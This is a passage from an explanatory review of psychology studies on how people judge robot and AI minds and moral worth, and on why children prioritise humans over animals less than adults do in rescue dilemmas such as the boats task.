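| Group | Understands harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.21 | 51.14 |
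| Robots wear out | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| Robots die in mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

Moral concern was about 15 points lower for the robots in the mines (d = 0.57 compared with the control group, and 0.50 compared with the robots that wore out). De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own values. People who benefit from sending robots to their deaths feel better if they believe the robots don't understand what is happening. Similarly, earlier research found that people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when a description classed them as food animals.

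If this is right, some doubts about robot minds are excuses. However, in the researchers' own analysis, the belief that robots understand harm accounts for only about a quarter of the drop (4.2 of the 15.8 points between the mine and control groups). Participants may also have reasoned that someone has to go into the mine and that it should be a robot rather than a human. That judgement about moral priority wouldn't require them to change their minds about what robots understand.

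The result also conflicts with responses to Ward's story of George, a robot stabbed by a scientist, where the harm led people to see more mind in the victim. The effects may differ because the stabbing had an obvious villain and no purpose, whereas the mine work spares human miners. Nobody has compared the two stories in one experiment.

Study 6 had no human version, so it can't measure the gap between humans and robots. A score of 51 is close to "neither agree nor disagree", and most people would surely agree more strongly that it's wrong to let a human die when this can be avoided.

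### Did participants accept that the robot had a human mind?

A participant can read that a robot is mentally indistinguishable from a human and not believe it. The descriptions also left room for doubt. Study 3 described the robots as "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", but then explained this by how they look, move, converse and work. A reader could accept all of that and still think that the robots have no inner experience. The text never said that the robot feels pain.

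In two of the studies, participants strongly doubted that the robot had a human mind. Study 2 asked them to rate how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul, and the human averaged 8.60 out of 10 and the humanlike robot 1.68. Study 3 added empathy and the ability to experience meaning, and the human averaged 7.01 and the robot 1.72. Participants' ratings therefore can't show how they would treat a robot they believed had a human mind.

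De Freitas and colleagues adjusted Study 3's results for these perceived qualities and for whether participants saw the employee as a living organism. The gap in opinions of the shop then shrank from 1.56 points to 0.19 and was no longer significant. They conclude that people deny robots these qualities because robots aren't biological, and rate them lower as a result. If so, the whole gap comes from people doubting the robot's mind because of what it is made of.

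The adjustment is weaker evidence than it seems, because adjusting for whether participants saw the target as a living organism comes close to adjusting for the label itself. They gave the robot 0.95 out of 10 on that question and the human 7.62, so we should expect little of the label's effect to remain. It is unclear why the human scored only 7.62, though some participants may have suspected a trick or answered carelessly. A better check is to look only at people who judged robots. In Study 2, those who credited the robot with more consciousness and soul were only slightly more comfortable with it (r = 0.18), which leaves about 97 per cent of the variation in comfort unexplained.

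Study 4 tried to change people's beliefs about whether robots could have conscious minds. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that they could or that they couldn't, and then wrote down why the arguments were probably true. Belief that robots could eventually have such minds averaged 6.36 after the favourable video and 3.02 after the other. Participants who saw the favourable video were also more comfortable with the idea of a robot waiting on them in a restaurant (5.19 versus 3.71) and more interested in one as a companion (3.50 versus 1.87). Because participants had been asked to support the video's arguments in writing, these answers may partly reflect a wish to please the researchers.

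The researchers also let each participant choose where to donate one dollar. Fifty per cent of those who saw the favourable video chose an organisation that the researchers described as promoting humanlike robots, compared with 40 per cent of the others. With about 100 people per group, the true difference could be anywhere from 24 points in the same direction to 4 points in the opposite direction. Someone could also want more humanlike robots without wanting to protect them.

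In Study 5, the gap did depend on people's attitudes. Two days beforehand, participants had rated statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". The 35 per cent with the lowest scores for anti-robot speciesism rated the shop about equally well whether the employee was human or known to be a robot. The other participants' higher scores may not reflect bias, because a person who is sure that no robot will ever feel anything would also agree with that statement. This scale, too, fails to separate doubt that robots can have minds from a tendency to value those minds less.

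De Freitas and colleagues also point out that participants found the robot as easy to imagine as the human. But this doesn't show that participants believed in the robot, since most people can easily imagine a ghost whether or not they believe in ghosts.

For moral concern, then, the question stays open. Study 6 asked whether the robot would understand harm, but not whether it would feel any.

### When is doubt about a robot's mind a bias?

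De Freitas and colleagues would reply that doubting the robot's consciousness is itself the bias, because if a human and a robot behave identically and both claim to be conscious, there is no reason to believe only the human.

Humanlike behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness in a robot than in a human. Each of us knows from experience that we are conscious, and other humans have the same kind of brain. A robot might behave like a human only because engineers built it to. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it's possible at all. The philosopher Tom McClelland argues, in a release from the University of Cambridge, that agnosticism is the only justifiable stance, because we have no valid test for AI consciousness and won't have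 one for the foreseeable future.

However, 1.7 out of 10 is lower than agnosticism would suggest. Some participants may hold what *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) calls biological essentialism, the view that only living things can be conscious. They would see a robot with a human mind as a contradiction and would not accept one however it was described.

Strong doubts about AI consciousness are common. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a preprint by Ladak and Caviola, participants imagined future AI systems whose behaviour, appearance and functioning were indistinguishable from a human's. Across five experiments with 3,455 people, they rated such systems on average about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Participants disagreed widely about the more advanced systems, with many giving very low ratings and others very high ones.

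Ratings rose when experts vouched for the system's consciousness and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Being a copy shouldn't raise a biological essentialist's rating, so at least some participants weren't strict essentialists. But ratings also rose when participants formed an emotional bond with the system, which is little evidence that it feels. Ratings rose most when the AI had gradually changed from a human into a machine and kept its memories. It still ended up as an AI, so participants can't have cared only about what it was finally made of.

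Researchers at LMU Munich found that people's doubts about AI minds also depend on how the question is worded. According to *IA pode agir como gente* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, 1,092 people in Britain read about humans and AIs that varied in how much they responded to their surroundings, such as sounds or other people's emotions. They rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. When they were asked about "awareness" instead of "consciousness", the gap narrowed and the ratings depended more on behaviour. People seem fairly willing to accept that a machine notices things. Sytsma and Machery found in 2010 that non-philosophers were more willing to say that robots see red than that they feel pain, and pain probably matters more for whether harming a robot is wrong.

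### A thousand digital pigs

In *Substratism*, Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) propose the term "substratism" for the bias of giving AIs less moral weight because they run on silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. In five studies with 2,129 people, they developed an eight-item questionnaire to measure this bias. People with higher scores were more likely to put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations.

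The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, describes a part of this research in which participants imagined people and pigs copied exactly onto computers. In this scenario, the copies thought, remembered and felt pleasure and pain as the originals did. When participants could protect only one side, they preferred to protect one biological human over roughly 1,000 digital humans, and one ordinary pig over 1,000 digital pigs.

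The choice between pigs is more informative because loyalty to one's own species can explain why people save a human, but not why they save one pig instead of a thousand digital ones. Either people care about the material itself, or they don't believe that the digital pigs feel, even though the pigs were described as capable of pain.

Suppose a participant would value digital humans as much as biological ones if they had feelings, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that they do. The expected weight of 1,000 digital humans is then that of 100 biological humans, so the participant should protect the digital humans. By this reasoning, doubt alone would lead someone to protect one biological human instead only if they put the chance below one in a thousand.

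But few people decide this way, and there is a sensible reason not to. The copies are all of one kind, so probably either all of them feel or none do. Protecting them therefore carries a 90 per cent risk of giving up a real person for a thousand programs that feel nothing. A participant might refuse that risk without prejudice, but would still have to think the description is probably false.

*Substratism* also found that scores were weakly related or unrelated to other prejudices. If people devalued AIs out of general hostility to outsiders, the link would probably be stronger. People who felt threatened by AI tended to score higher, though this feeling could be a cause of the bias or a result of it.

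A more direct test would make participants equally unsure whether a robot and a biological being are conscious. Researchers could tell one group that an unresponsive human patient has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, tell another group the same about a robot, and ask each group whether to save that individual or a healthy dog. If participants accepted the odds and still saved the patient more often than the robot, doubt about minds couldn't fully explain the difference, though loyalty to humans might. Replacing the patient with an unresponsive pig would remove that loyalty, leaving the material each is made of as the only explanation.

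### What Americans think about AI and feeling

Surveys separate questions about p and w more than most experiments do. The main series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run since 2021. The latest wave with published figures dates from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares 1,099 adults from a nationally representative sample with 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The table gives percentages.

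| Belief | Sample | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient robots/AIs exist | Representative | 17 | 45 | 38 |
| Sentient robots/AIs exist | Prolific | 11 | 64 | 25 |
| Sentient robots/AIs are possible | Representative | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Sentient robots/AIs are possible | Prolific | 41 | 25 | 34 |

About one American in six thought that sentient AI already existed, but only a quarter ruled out the possibility altogether. Specialists are much more confident that it is possible. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an interview with Caviola, the host cites a survey in which experts put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent.

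The Prolific sample also expressed less moral concern for AI, and differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of that gap. De Freitas and colleagues recruited all their participants on Prolific, so their Study 6 may understate how much the general public would care about the robots.

When survey questions assume that an AI is sentient, many people support some protection for it. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin cite a 2023 AIMS report in which 71.1 per cent of respondents believed that sentient AI systems should be treated with respect, and 57.4 per cent supported developing welfare standards for them. In an earlier survey by other researchers, only about a third accepted or leaned towards the view that sentient AI systems should be legal persons with protected interests. Support seems to fall as the protection becomes more demanding. Respondents did not have to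 choose between an AI and a human in any of these questions.

*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that Americans' moral concern for AI and the amount of mind they saw in it both increased significantly between 2021 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, the survey asked "how many years from now do you think that robots/AIs will be sentient?", and the median answer was five, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the survey's first two waves.

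Support for banning the development of sentient AI has also grown, from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024, excluding people with no opinion. This is not clear evidence of concern for AIs, because people may want a ban either to prevent machines from suffering or because they find the idea of a sentient machine frightening.

Whether opinion has moved further by 2026 is unknown. The institute ran the survey again in 2025, but Pauketat's summary doesn't include the results, and AI has progressed rapidly in the nearly two years since the 2024 interviews. The British experiments suggest that people still see a large difference between human and artificial consciousness, but the experiments weren't repeated over time, so they can't show a trend. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) describes public scepticism as high but expects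 that it may weaken as people form emotional bonds with AI companions. Such bonds raised ratings in his experiments with Ladak, but participants only imagined an interaction, whereas some people now talk to the same chatbot every day.

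## Do children put humans before animals?

Young children put humans before animals much less consistently than adults do. In the boats study by Wilks et al., only about a third of American children aged 5 to 9 saved one person rather than one dog, and most saved 100 dogs rather than one person. But the same children clearly favoured a person over a pig.

### The boats task

Wilks et al. tested children in a laboratory, a museum, schools and parks, and at festivals. After exclusions, they had 207 children, as well as 222 American adults who answered the same questions online. Before the main task, the children practised by choosing whether to save one bike or ten pens. An experimenter then explained what their choice meant (for example, that the bike would be saved and the pens would not) and let them change their minds as often as they liked.

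Each participant then made 18 choices. Seven were between people and dogs, with one person against 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs, and one dog against 2, 10 or 100 people. Seven more used pigs instead of dogs. The other four were control questions, which set one person against 10 people, 10 worms or 10 plates, and one dog against one pig.

Wilks et al. excluded 28 children who failed both the plates and the worms questions, which check whether children simply prefer the larger number. Another 38 failed one of the two, but excluding them as well didn't change the main findings. Unlike the plates question, the worms question is a slightly odd test of understanding, because a child who saves 10 worms over a person may have understood the question and care a lot about worms.

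### One against one

A liking for big numbers can't affect the choice when each boat holds a single passenger. The table gives percentages of participants.

| Choice | Group | Save the human | Save the animal | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or dog | Children | 35 | 28 | 37 |
| Human or dog | Adults | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| Human or pig | Children | 57 | 18 | 25 |
| Human or pig | Adults | 93 | 3 | 4 |

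Children split almost evenly between the person and the dog. The percentages correspond to about 72 children saving the person and 58 saving the dog, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the pig, about 118 saved the person and 37 saved the pig, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The statement by Wilks et al., in a summary for general readers, that children "lacked this prohuman bias" is true of dogs at most. Some later papers overstate the result even more. Three times as many children saved the person as saved the pig, but *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (McGuire, Bagus and colleagues, 2025) describes them as equally likely to save humans, dogs and pigs.

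*Children Are More Likely to Prioritize the Needs of Animals*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the study, points out that the 37 per cent of children who couldn't decide between the person and the dog are a large group. Many of them probably gave the two similar weight, because most children chose the dogs once there were several in the boat.

### A hundred dogs

When one boat held a human and the other held 100 dogs, 71 per cent of children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of adults saved the human. The abstract's claim that "almost all adults" saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs is wrong for dogs by the paper's own figures, since nearly four in ten adults either saved the dogs or couldn't decide. The claim may be more accurate for pigs, but the text gives no percentage for 100 pigs.

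Children's choices about pigs also depended on the number of animals. Most chose to save one person over one pig, but most chose to save 10 pigs over one person. Most adults chose to save one person even over 100 dogs.

### How the bias score works

To compare the groups on all seven choices at once, Wilks et al. gave each participant a "bias score" for dogs and another for pigs. The points at stake in a choice depend on x, the number of beings in the fuller boat:

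points = log₂(2x)

The score uses a base-2 logarithm, so a choice earns one more point each time the larger group doubles. The values for larger groups of 1, 2, 10 and 100 are 1, 2, 4.32 and 7.64. Saving one human over 100 dogs therefore counts for more than saving one human over 10 dogs, but less than twice as much.

The formula leaves unclear which answers earn points. Wilks et al. give a maximum score of 14.96, which is exactly 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64. This suggests that only four of the seven choices can add to the score. If participants earned points every time they saved the human side, the maximum would be about 28.9, because all seven choices include humans to save.

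Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) confirm this in a Polish replication, *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*. They followed the American scoring and list the points for every answer. The largest group in their dilemmas had 50 members. Replacing it with a group of 100 gives the following points for the American task.

| Choice | Human side saved | Can't decide | Animal side saved |
|---|---|---|---|
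| 1 human or 100 dogs | 7.64 | 3.82 | 0 |
| 1 human or 10 dogs | 4.32 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 1 human or 2 dogs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 human or 1 dog | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 humans or 1 dog | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 humans or 1 dog | 0 | −2.16 | −4.32 |
| 100 humans or 1 dog | 0 | −3.82 | −7.64 |

Saving the larger group scores zero. This is reasonable because someone who saves ten people over one dog may think that people matter more, or may just be counting lives. Only saving the smaller group has to come from a preference for one species.

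A participant who saves one human over one dog, but not over two, scores 1. One who saves the human over two dogs but not ten scores 3, and one who saves the human over ten but not 100 scores 7.32. Anyone who always saves the human scores 14.96. More than half of that maximum comes from the choice involving 100 dogs, so the score depends heavily on how people respond to a very large number of dogs.

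### Reading the averages

On this scale, children averaged 0.24 for dogs and 4.58 for pigs, while adults averaged 9.89 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. The children's average for dogs did not differ significantly from zero, and Wilks et al. conclude that children on average tended not to prioritise humans over dogs.

A score of zero is supposed to mean that the participant values both species equally. But a child who answers "can't decide" every time also scores zero, because the half points cancel out. The children's scores for dogs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.66, so some leaned strongly towards people and others towards dogs.

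A rough calculation suggests that the adults fell into two groups when choosing between people and dogs, a majority who let no number of dogs outweigh a person and a minority whose answers were much closer to the children's. Few adults may have scored near the average of 9.89. Suppose that the 61 per cent who saved one human over 100 dogs also put humans first in every other choice. Each of them would score 14.96, and together they would contribute 9.13 points to the average. The other 39 per cent would then have to average only about 2 points.

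The children's average score for pigs was 4.58. A child who would switch from saving the person to saving the pigs somewhere between two and ten pigs would score lower than this, and one who would switch somewhere between ten and a hundred would score higher. Most children saved ten pigs over one person, so the typical child probably had the lower score, and a minority who always saved the person pulled the average up.

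### Do children think more highly of animals' minds?

Children and adults made very different choices, even though they gave similar answers when Wilks et al. asked about intelligence and the capacity to feel. Both groups rated humans highest, dogs next and pigs lowest, with gaps of about the same size. So the children's choices don't seem to come from a belief that dogs are nearly as clever as people or feel just as much.

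Among both children and adults, the bigger the difference participants saw between human and animal intelligence, the more they tended to put humans first. Beliefs about the capacity to feel did not significantly predict either group's scores. The scale had only four points, from "not at all" to "a lot", so it may have missed some real differences.

The Polish study gives a stronger reason to doubt that the age difference comes from beliefs about minds. Polish children rated chimpanzees further below humans than adults did, both in intelligence (0.75 points below, compared with 0.55 for adults) and in the capacity to feel (0.65 compared with 0.22). If beliefs about minds alone determined their choices, the children should have favoured humans over chimpanzees more strongly than the adults did, but they favoured humans less strongly.

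### Children who know dogs

In the first study, 45% of the American children had regular contact with a dog. They leaned slightly towards saving dogs over people, with an average of −2.26, while the other children leaned slightly towards people, with an average of 2.40. The overall average was close to zero (0.24) because the two groups leaned in opposite directions. The children with regular dog contact also favoured humans over pigs less strongly, with an average of 3.02 compared with 5.95 for the others.

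Contact with dogs can't explain why adults differ from children. More adults than children had such contact (69 per cent of adults), and adults with it still averaged 9.10 for dogs, only a little below the 11.83 for adults without it. Adults who saw a dog every day were far more likely to put the human first than children who rarely saw one.

It is also unclear whether knowing a dog changes how children choose. Families that keep dogs may talk about animals differently, and a child who already loves dogs may have persuaded the family to get one. The result for pigs is consistent with either explanation, since living with a dog might make a child care about animals generally, or parents who care about animals might buy a dog and also pass that concern on to their children.

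In the Polish study, exposure to animals didn't predict children's choices. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues used one measure of exposure for both species, which counted children as exposed to dogs if they had one at home or regularly met one belonging to friends or family, and to chimpanzees if they had ever seen one. A trip to the zoo is a much weaker experience than growing up with a dog, so the study is not a close test of the American result.

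### What would a good person do?

In the second study by Wilks et al., 61 children aged 7 to 9 and 64 adults judged which boat Mr. X, the man who always does the right thing, would save.

The difference between the age groups remained. Children averaged 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, while adults averaged 10.66 for dogs and 12.02 for pigs. So the children weren't simply admitting to a fondness for dogs while believing that a good person would save the human. But this holds only if they thought about Mr. X's choice separately from their own. A seven-year-old who would save the dogs may assume that any good man would do the same.

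The children's average for dogs was significantly above zero this time. Wilks et al. suggest that children may put humans first slightly more when they think about what is right, or that they may have been guessing what adults believe. They also say that the increase may be due to chance. It could well be, since the rise from 0.24 to 1.74 has a standard error of about 0.9 points and falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Less contact with dogs can't explain the rise, because 68 per cent of these children had regular contact, more than in the first study. Children with regular contact averaged 0.78 and the others 4.25. Contact didn't significantly predict their scores, but the comparison involved few children.

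### From five to nine, and after

Wilks et al. had predicted that older children would put humans first more than younger ones, based on a picture-sorting study by Neldner and colleagues (2018), *The developmental origins of moral concern*. In that study, children's total concern for the beings didn't grow with age, but older children drew finer distinctions between levels of concern and were less willing to exclude a being from moral concern entirely.

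The prediction failed. Age correlated only weakly with the score for dogs (r = 0.12, p = 0.07) and hardly at all with the score for pigs (r = 0.04). There was no trend in the second study either.

If the small correlation of 0.12 with age were real, the score for dogs would rise by about 0.6 points a year, or about 2.4 points between the ages of five and nine. That is only a quarter of the difference between children and adults. Most of the change must therefore come after nine, unless the adults, who grew up decades earlier, were already different as children.

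Older adults tended to put humans before dogs more strongly than younger adults did. Wilks et al. suggest that attitudes may have shifted between generations, perhaps partly because of the animal rights movement since the 1970s. Their data can't separate the effect of growing older from that of being born earlier, because each person took part only once.

A German survey by Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026), *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, covers the ages that the boats study skipped. It asked 571 people aged 8 to 74 how far they agreed with statements such as "Animals are worth less than humans". Agreement rose most steeply at around age 17, but this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval 13.5 to 22.5). This survey also compared different people at different ages. The children answered in school in 2024 and the adults online in 2022, and some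 of the adults were recruited through vegetarian and vegan forums to include more people who don't eat meat. Agreement with such statements also doesn't show how many animals someone would sacrifice to save a person.

### Toy trains in Poland

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues tested 170 children aged 6 to 9 in an urban part of Silesia, in southern Poland. All the children were taking Catholic religion classes at school. The researchers thought people in Poland might put humans first more than Americans do, partly because some Christian teaching presents animals as there for human use. The team includes Wilks and Caviola, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

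The children saw LEGO figures on two railway tracks and pointed to where a runaway train should go. People were on one track and either dogs or chimpanzees were on the other, in groups of up to 50. The researchers describe this as a dilemma about harming, but it is closer to a rescue dilemma than most trolley cases because the train was not already headed for one group. The experimenter also repeated each choice in terms of whom the child would save.

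For comparison, 178 Polish adults saw photographs of the same figures online. Only one child had used the "can't decide" option, so the researchers left that child out and removed the option for these adults. Another group of adults, who had the option, gave a similar overall result.

So many American children were undecided that a direct comparison with the American percentages would be misleading. The table therefore leaves out undecided Americans and gives the percentage of the remaining participants who saved one human over one animal.

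| Country | Animal | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Dog | 56 | 91 |
| United States | Pig | 76 | 97 |
| Poland | Dog | 58 | 83 |
| Poland | Chimpanzee | 72 | 89 |

Counted this way, Polish and American children made almost the same choice between a person and a dog. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues suggest that Polish children may put humans first more strongly, because their average bias score for dogs was 2.18, significantly above zero, while the American average was not. But part of that difference may come from the task. This count leaves out the undecided children, and we can't tell which they would have chosen if they had been pointing at a toy railway.

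Polish children put humans first less than Polish adults did, which replicates the American result, but the gap was smaller. For dogs, Polish adults averaged 7.34, about 0.7 standard deviations above Polish children, whereas American adults were about 1.4 standard deviations above American children. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues report a Bayes factor of more than 10¹⁸ in favour of a successful replication, which means that the data fit the earlier result far better than they fit no age difference. It doesn't mean that the difference was equally large in both countries. The Polish adults were also about 11 years younger on average than the American adults, and in both countries younger adults put humans before dogs less strongly than older adults did.

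Children and adults gave chimpanzees lower priority than the researchers had expected. Both groups put humans before chimpanzees more strongly than before dogs, although chimpanzees are our close relatives and the adults rated them as more intelligent than dogs. Children rated dogs as more intelligent, so intelligence might explain the children's choices but not the adults'. Familiarity with dogs and affection for them seem more likely explanations.

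In another task, participants could give a snack to a person, a dog or a chimpanzee, all of whom loved it. Seventy-one per cent of children and 61 per cent of adults gave it to the dog, while only 16 per cent of children and 29 per cent of adults gave it to the person. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues take the age difference as evidence that children also value animals more than adults do when handing out benefits. The task seems too weak to support that conclusion. Most adults who would save a person from a train still gave the dog the snack, presumably because people often feed dogs and the person could find something else to eat. The researchers also mention that feeding an animal may be a kind of play.

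### Other animals and other countries

No failed replication of the boats task seems to have been published, but few teams have tried to replicate it. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues used monkeys as the animals and found the same difference between children and adults in the United States and Spain. Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, cite five papers for the claim that children are generally less speciesist than adults, but several of the papers share authors, and not all of them are about whom to save. The same article describes work by Hussar and Harris in which children judged harming an animal to be worse than equally harming a familiar person, such as a sibling, though this work was about wrongness rather than whom to save.

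Dogs, pigs and chimpanzees are also a narrow and fairly appealing selection of animals. Faunalytics' *Children love animals let's keep it that way* summarises a study in which children and adults ranked which animals they would save if medicine were scarce, including insects, a shark and a jellyfish. Younger children placed the highest value on how an animal looked. They might save ten dogs over one person, but not ten spiders. Wilks et al. mention this limit, and add that children might favour humans more if the person in the boat were another child or had a name. They suspect that many children would save their mother over any number of animals.

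Nobody appears to have run the boats task outside the West. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues write that their results support the idea that speciesism is "culturally universal", but data from Poland and the United States are far from enough to show this. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that both countries are Western, industrialised and rich.

The closest evidence from a wider range of countries is about what people think animals feel. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner and colleagues, 2026) covers countries including China, Zambia, Peru and Syria. The study included 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults from 33 communities, according to Faunalytics' *Human Beliefs About Animal Minds*. People everywhere tended to stress the differences between human and animal thinking, starting early in life. According to the University of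 Western Australia's *Animals may feel like us, but the way we think is different*, how readily they credited animals with feelings varied a good deal by culture. These beliefs are a poor basis for predicting rescue choices, because in the American study beliefs about animals' feelings didn't significantly predict whom children or adults saved.

Research on duties to other people also suggests that the American pattern may not hold everywhere. Marshall and colleagues describe a study in which children aged five to ten in five countries judged whether a bystander had to help a child who had fallen or was hungry. Young children in every country thought that even a stranger had to help. In the United States and Germany, older children thought that only parents did. Older children in India and Japan generally still held strangers responsible, and those in Uganda did so even more than younger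 children there.

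## Why does the priority for humans grow with age?

Children in the boats study rated the minds of dogs and pigs much as adults did, but were far more willing to save them. They may give the same facts different weight. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola and colleagues consider four ways in which this could happen:

- Children give less weight to species, so being human counts for less with them than with adults.
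- Children give less weight to intelligence. Humans are usually cleverer than animals, so someone who cares less about cleverness will put humans first less often.
- Children favour less intelligent beings because these seem more vulnerable.
- Children choose more evenly between any two parties, whatever the parties are.

The researchers designed their experiments to separate the first three. They raise the fourth as a possible limitation.

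### The magic snow

In the story, magical snow fell long ago and changed the intelligence of humans and monkeys at random, and their descendants inherited the changes. Participants saw a picture of green and purple people and monkeys. One colour meant "really smart": these characters could speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future. The other colour meant "less smart", with none of these abilities. Participants learned that a person and a monkey of the same colour were equally smart, and that everyone in the picture could feel the same emotions and pain and could easily survive alone. The researchers excluded anyone who failed any of the four comprehension questions twice.

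Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. They were 122 Americans (64 adults and 58 children) and 185 Spaniards (91 adults and 94 children). The children were aged 6 to 10. In the table, a score of −1 would mean that everyone saved the first party, and 1 would mean that everyone saved the second. "Can't decide" counted as 0.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
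|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Smart person or smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Smart person or super smart monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| Smart person or less smart person | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
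| Smart monkey or less smart monkey | −0.52 | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.34 |

In both countries, children and adults chose differently even when the person and the monkey were equally smart, which suggests that they differ in more than how much they value intelligence. The percentages below are inferred from the averages and standard deviations for the case where both were smart, which fit only one split of the answers in each group. Among Americans, 66 per cent of adults saved the person and 3 per cent the monkey, compared with 36 and 22 per cent of children. In Spain, the figures were 64 and 3 per cent for adults, and 53 and 35 per cent for children. Many Spanish children therefore saved the monkey where an adult would have said "can't decide".

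The choices between two people or two monkeys test how much participants value intelligence, because both options are the same species. American adults clearly favoured the smarter of the two, but American children didn't. Spanish children favoured the smarter one about as much as Spanish adults did. The Spanish children were older than the American children, averaging 8.5 years compared with 6.7, which may explain the difference between the countries.

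The table also allows a rough estimate of how much intelligence contributes to the age difference. In the most realistic choice, between a smart person and a less smart monkey, American children and adults were 0.89 apart. In the two choices where the person and the monkey were equally intelligent, the gaps were 0.48 and 0.61. So between a third and a half of the realistic gap in the American sample may come from children caring less than adults about intelligence. In Spain, the gap was 0.44 in the realistic choice and 0.42 or 0.34 when intelligence was equal, so intelligence explains little of the gap there. These shares are imprecise because the samples are small.

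If children favoured less intelligent beings because they seemed more vulnerable, they should have saved the less smart monkey more readily than the smart one. American children did so slightly when the other boat held a smart person (0.12 compared with −0.14), but the difference wasn't significant, and Spanish children tended to do the opposite. In both countries, the monkey that children saved most readily in one-against-one choices was the "super smart" one, which was cleverer than any person.

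This counts against only one version of the vulnerability explanation, because a child might see any monkey, clever or not, as defenceless against people. Marshall and colleagues note that when Hussar and Harris asked children why it was wrong to hurt an animal, the children tended to mention how vulnerable animals are.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that children are less speciesist than adults. The experiments support this explanation better than the one based on intelligence. But the story, like the one about chimpanzees in *Humans first*, didn't specify how long each party would live or who would miss them. Adults may think about these things more than six-year-olds do, so part of the growing priority for humans could come from a greater awareness of what a human death involves rather than a stronger preference for the human species.

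### Do children choose evenly whatever the options?

The American children's averages were within 0.2 of zero in every choice except the one with the super smart monkey. That includes the choice between a smart person and a less smart one, where both are human. Children who had no firm preferences, or who often answered at random, would produce the same results.

The Spanish experiment allows a further check because it included six choices of one against five, scored in the same way.

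| Choice | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|
| Smart person or five less smart monkeys | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Smart person or five smart monkeys | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Less smart person or five less smart monkeys | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Less smart person or five smart monkeys | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Smart person or five less smart people | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Smart monkey or five less smart monkeys | 0.48 | 0.06 |

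Adults clearly preferred to save five people over one, but children did not reliably do so. About 55 per cent of the children saved the five and 38 per cent saved the one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Adults valued intelligence at least as much as children did, so the fact that the five were less smart than the one probably doesn't explain why only adults clearly preferred the five. If children don't reliably save five humans over one, their weak preference for a human over a monkey may be poor evidence of how they value different species. None of the four choices between a person and five monkeys showed a significant difference between children and adults.

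Caviola and colleagues accept that children may be more inclined to treat both options equally, whatever the options are. They say the lack of an age difference is hard to interpret, because intelligence, species and number may combine in complicated ways, and perhaps differently in children and adults. They also note that children were somewhat more willing than adults to save the monkeys in all four choices.

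In the table, adults responded more strongly to numbers than children did. When the smart person faced five smart monkeys instead of one, the adults' average moved by 0.76 and the children's by 0.55, and adults also moved further in the other three comparisons of this kind. This suggests that the larger number drew adults towards the monkeys and hid part of their stronger preference for humans. We would therefore expect a smaller age gap with five monkeys even if children do give species less weight.

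A tendency to choose more evenly also doesn't explain several of the results. It would always put children's averages closer to zero than adults', but in both countries children leaned towards the super smart monkey more strongly than adults leaned towards the person. Spanish children preferred a smarter person to a less smart one almost as strongly as adults did. Children also distinguished between animals in the boats study and in the Polish replication by Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues.

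Children may tend to choose evenly whatever the options are. This is a more serious problem for the American half of *Becoming Speciesist*, where some of the younger children may also have lost track of a complicated story. Researchers could check for it by adding a choice on which children surely have a view, such as one between a bully and a kind child. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, children cared less about villains, such as bullies, than about objects, such as shoes. If children chose between the bully and the kind child as decisively as adults did, a general tendency to choose evenly could not explain their answers about monkeys.

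### What children look for in an animal

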